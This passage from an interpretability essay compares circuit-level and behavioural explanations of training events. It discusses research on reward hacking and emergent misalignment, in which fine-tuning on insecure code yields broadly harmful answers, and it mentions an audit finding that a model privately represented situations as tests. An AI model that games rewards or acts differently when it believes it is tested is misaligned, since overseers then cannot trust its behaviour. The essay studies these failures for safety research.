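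The third premise needs evidence in each case. Li and colleagues (2025), cited by Biderman and colleagues, trained hundreds of small models and found that particular attention patterns correlated with how the models behaved on unfamiliar kinds of input. Barez and colleagues describe work by Bruijns and colleagues (2026) in which models that saw one task before another during pretraining developed separable circuits for the two tasks, which made later refusal training more targeted. But the order of the tasks is a training setting, so a behavioural account could link it directly to the result of the refusal training, leaving out only the reason for the link.

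The main objection to circuit-level explanations is that different mechanisms can produce the same training event. Grokking, for example, occurs even in kernel machines, which have no circuits in the usual sense. An explanation based on one circuit applies only to runs that contain that circuit, while a behavioural law may apply to every run in which the event occurs.

Whether a circuit account adds explanatory value depends on the question. In the starred-names example, where 45 runs used tags and five used positions, the training data explain the drop in loss in every run, while the circuits indicate which five are likely to fail on longer lists. Testing every run on longer lists would take less work than finding the circuits, but someone has to think of that test. The circuit account is therefore most useful when there are too many possible tests to try.

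### Better interventions

If a circuit produces an ability, researchers can act on that ability by intervening on the circuit's parts. The circuit account adds value if these interventions work better than changing the training data, or reveal something that changing the data would not.

In a 2024 study discussed by Biderman and colleagues, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between language models to find out what makes a model recite a passage word for word. More than half of the swaps that produced memorised tokens relied only on components for general language modelling. This circuit-level finding helps explain why attempts to make a model forget a passage often make it worse at language overall. A count of how often the passage appeared in the training text would not have predicted that side effect.

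External interventions can take less work, however, and some are effective. According to Barez and colleagues, a project called Deep Ignorance filtered text related to biological hazards out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and the method did not require finding a circuit. In a follow-up, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. They labelled the tokens using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns called features. Information from inside the network therefore improved the intervention, although a list of features gives much less detail than a circuit.

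With another method, gradient routing, researchers choose in advance where a circuit will form, so they don't have to find it. They restrict which weights receive updates for a particular concept, so the relevant computation develops in a region that they can later switch off. They need to know where the circuit is but not what algorithm it implements.

### Warnings before behaviour changes

Internal measurements might reveal an ability before any behavioural test does. For that to work, the mechanism behind the ability has to form before the ability shows in behaviour, researchers have to recognise the mechanism while it is forming, and its formation has to lead to the ability often enough that a warning is worth acting on. The warning also has to improve on the best forecast made without internal measurements.

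There is good evidence that some mechanisms form before scores improve, as the rule in grokking and the syntactic attention pattern in BERT did. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Zucchet and colleagues, in which circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, shortly before the model's factual knowledge improved rapidly.

There is much less evidence that the other requirements are met. As Barez and colleagues point out, nearly all of these demonstrations are retrospective, like Nanda and colleagues' use of restricted loss. We can't tell how often the same signal would be a false alarm by studying only runs in which the ability appeared.

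When the ability is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most warnings wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training runs will acquire a dangerous ability. A measure flags 18 of them, plus 49 (5 per cent) of the other 980. It misses only two dangerous runs, but just 18 of its 67 warnings, or 27 per cent, are correct.

External forecasts, which don't require a circuit, have already had some success. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning, a short period of further training on a particular task, makes an ability emerge in less capable models than usual. They measured in small models how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and used the resulting "emergence law" to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Jones and colleagues (2025) used a small sample of queries to forecast rare harmful answers across up to 1,000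 times as many queries.

Abahana and colleagues (2026) predicted reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards while the quality of its answers falls. They used uncertainty in the reward model, the drift of the trained model and the diversity of its outputs. Their predictor had an area under the curve of 0.82, so it scored a randomly chosen case that later showed reward hacking above a randomly chosen one that did not 82 per cent of the time. An internal early-warning measure would have to improve on this figure to add predictive value.

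To compare an internal measure fairly with an external forecast, researchers would fix the measure and its alarm threshold on one set of training runs, then apply both to new runs before anyone knows the outcome. They would give the external forecast the same information and compute. Barez and colleagues consider this kind of prospective forecasting underdeveloped for most abilities that matter for safety.

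### Predictions about new inputs

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Predicting from a behavioural account means extrapolating from the inputs researchers have tried. If a circuit performs the same operations on other inputs, someone who knows those operations can work out the result. The study of how GPT-2 completes names used this reasoning to predict the errors that an extra "Mary" would cause.

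The weak point of a circuit account is its assumption that the same circuit still produces the behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Another component may dominate on those inputs, or the supposed circuit may reflect the examples that researchers used to find it. Biderman and colleagues describe work by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on neurons in BERT that seemed to represent simple concepts, partly because the test sentences covered a narrow range.

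Biderman and colleagues therefore propose testing explanations on inputs where the supposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts should fail. For the starred names, longer lists would serve this purpose. Such inputs can refute the circuit account, unlike more examples of the familiar kind.

Another check that takes little compute is to run the same analysis on checkpoints from the start and end of training. Sparse autoencoders and methods that highlight influential pixels can produce plausible interpretations even of networks with random weights. If an analysis finds the supposed circuit as clearly at step 0 as at the end of training, the circuit's formation can't explain an event at step 4,000.

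### Emergent misalignment from outside and inside

Emergent misalignment is a recent training event for which there can be competing behavioural and internal explanations. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with hidden security flaws, also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The event to explain is the start of this broader behaviour during fine-tuning.

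A behavioural account needs an order parameter, a quantity that stays near zero before a transition and rises during it. The share of harmful answers to a fixed set of questions is an obvious choice. Researchers can then vary the training data and see whether the rise happens at a different point in training or disappears. Betley and colleagues found that training on the same kind of insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that narrow incorrect data in many domains cause broad misalignment, and that small amounts of harmless data can reverse it, even if they are unrelated to alignment. These results show the causal effect of changing the training data, and none of them requires access to activations.

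A single order parameter can be misleading. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of narrowly harmful data. Among the resulting models that gave harmful answers, some described themselves as misaligned and others identified themselves as aligned. A curve showing only the rate of harmful answers could look the same for both groups.

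The internal account attributes emergent misalignment to a shift in how the model represents characters, or personas. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that correspond to misaligned characters. Strengthening one of them, a "toxic persona" feature, increased misalignment, and suppressing it reduced misalignment. These experiments show how changing the representation affects the model when the training data stay the same, which researchers could not learn from the data alone.

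Researchers found the feature by comparing models before and after fine-tuning, so it could describe the result rather than a cause that already existed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this objection by extracting a persona direction before creating any misaligned model. It then tests the direction by removing and adding it, with matched random directions as controls. These tests are better evidence of causation than similarity between checkpoints, which would also appear if the direction merely accompanied the change.

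Most internal changes during fine-tuning are irrelevant to the harmful behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that only 7 to 27 per cent of features shifted, and that a small fraction accounted for most of the total shift. Most of the largest shifts were in features for matters such as the layout of the conversation. But in all the models, features for jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became stronger, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became weaker. The size of a shift therefore doesn't establish its importance, and the researchers selected about 30 candidate features per model for steering experiments.

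The two accounts answer different questions:

| What-if question | Account based on outputs | Account based on a persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| What if the user had a legitimate reason to ask for insecure code? | The broad effect should not appear | No answer until someone measures how this data moves the model |
| What if the data stay the same but researchers suppress the direction? | No answer | Less misalignment |
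| What if researchers add the direction to an ordinary model? | No answer | More misalignment |
| Will a harmful model describe itself as misaligned? | In some models but not others | Yes, if one coherent persona controls everything, which is wrong for some models |

Neither account derives the training step at which misalignment begins. The internal account may provide an earlier warning, since the toxic persona feature sometimes indicated that a training procedure would cause misalignment before the researchers' sampled answers did. The size of this advantage depends on how many answers are sampled. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a test of 100 samples will find no harmful answers about 90 per cent of the time, while a test of 3,000 will find none only about 5 per cent of the time. Researchers should therefore compare the feature with a larger behavioural test that costs the same.

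Whole-network measures have so far added less explanatory value. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The size of the gradient spiked at each switch and was lower during the safe phase. The paper suggests that the model may resist misalignment during training. But unfamiliar or hard-to-predict text also produces larger gradients, whatever its moral content, so supporting that reading would require a control with equally unfamiliar harmless text.

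A persona direction specifies a pattern in the activations, but a circuit account would also specify which components produce that pattern and how later layers turn it into a harmful answer. Fine-tuning might move the assistant towards a harmful character, or it might damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes separating these possibilities by adding a second training objective that preserves how the original model answers questionnaires in different personas. If the assistant still became harmful while the personas stayed distinct, the shift towards harmful behaviour would not depend on damage to that ability. The paper also recommends tracking internal and behavioural measures together throughout fine-tuning, with harmless training runs as controls.

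### The dispute over complete accounts

Researchers also disagree about how much effort to put into full mechanistic accounts. Biderman and colleagues want a science that lets people predict the outcome of training, intervene during it, and eventually design it to produce chosen properties. They argue that developers rely too heavily on correcting models after training. They respond to the objection that safety work can't wait for theory by agreeing that short-term fixes are often necessary. But they argue that many failures recur because nobody has addressed their origin in training.

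Their argument supports theories of training in general more than it supports circuit accounts. Their clearest example of success, the scaling laws for loss, is behavioural. Another example comes from memorisation research, where researchers predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text from later in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but better methods later confirmed the prediction. Researchers still have to show that circuit accounts can extend this success to properties that behavioural laws don't capture.

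Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how its models work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Another is the need to investigate incidents of models behaving badly. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will shape alignment, which is close to Biderman and colleagues' first goal. They disagree mainly about whether researchers need the full mechanism to do this.

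Some newer tools don't use circuits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe another's activations in words, and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers confirmed such findings by independent methods, which matters because the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful explanations. These descriptions can help identify what a checkpoint represents, but they don't show how training produced the representation.

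Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they can solve directly, with progress measured by experiment. An objection raised in one reply is that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have forecast the uses of their work. This is a reason to fund some ambitious research, but it doesn't show that complete circuit accounts are the ambitious goal most likely to succeed.

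Other researchers have become more optimistic about single neurons, which many had turned away from because they often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this picture was largely mistaken. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, which treated a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, about 90 per cent of cases had one main function and only 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata also followed neurons through training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which no longer contains the original letter pair. This history explains a combination that would look arbitrary in the finished network.

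Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, provide some support. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers Cammarata's work important but warns that the 90 per cent figure is not directly comparable with an older estimate of 1.7 per cent, and doubts that interpretability is about to be solved.

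Readable neurons would make circuit accounts easier to produce, which weakens the case for settling for external laws. But readable neurons alone would not explain a training event, because we could label every neuron at every checkpoint and still not know which changes mattered.

### Tests for any paper

A reader can apply these tests to any paper that explains a training event by a circuit:

- **Name the contrast.** Does the paper explain why the event happened at all, why it happened then, why it was so fast, or why the network found this solution?
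- **Find the best rival.** What would a formula based on data and training settings predict, given the same information and compute?
- **Delete the circuit.** Remove the description of the circuit from the argument. If the prediction still follows, the details did not contribute to it. The prediction of ungrokking, for instance, needs two competing circuits but not the waves.
- **Change the details.** Would the event still have happened with different heads or neurons? If so, the explanation should be more general.
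- **Check the dates.** Did the researchers fix the measure and the prediction before they saw the outcome, and did they count false alarms?
- **Leave familiar ground.** Does the account predict what happens with a new seed, in another model, or on inputs that break the obvious shortcuts?
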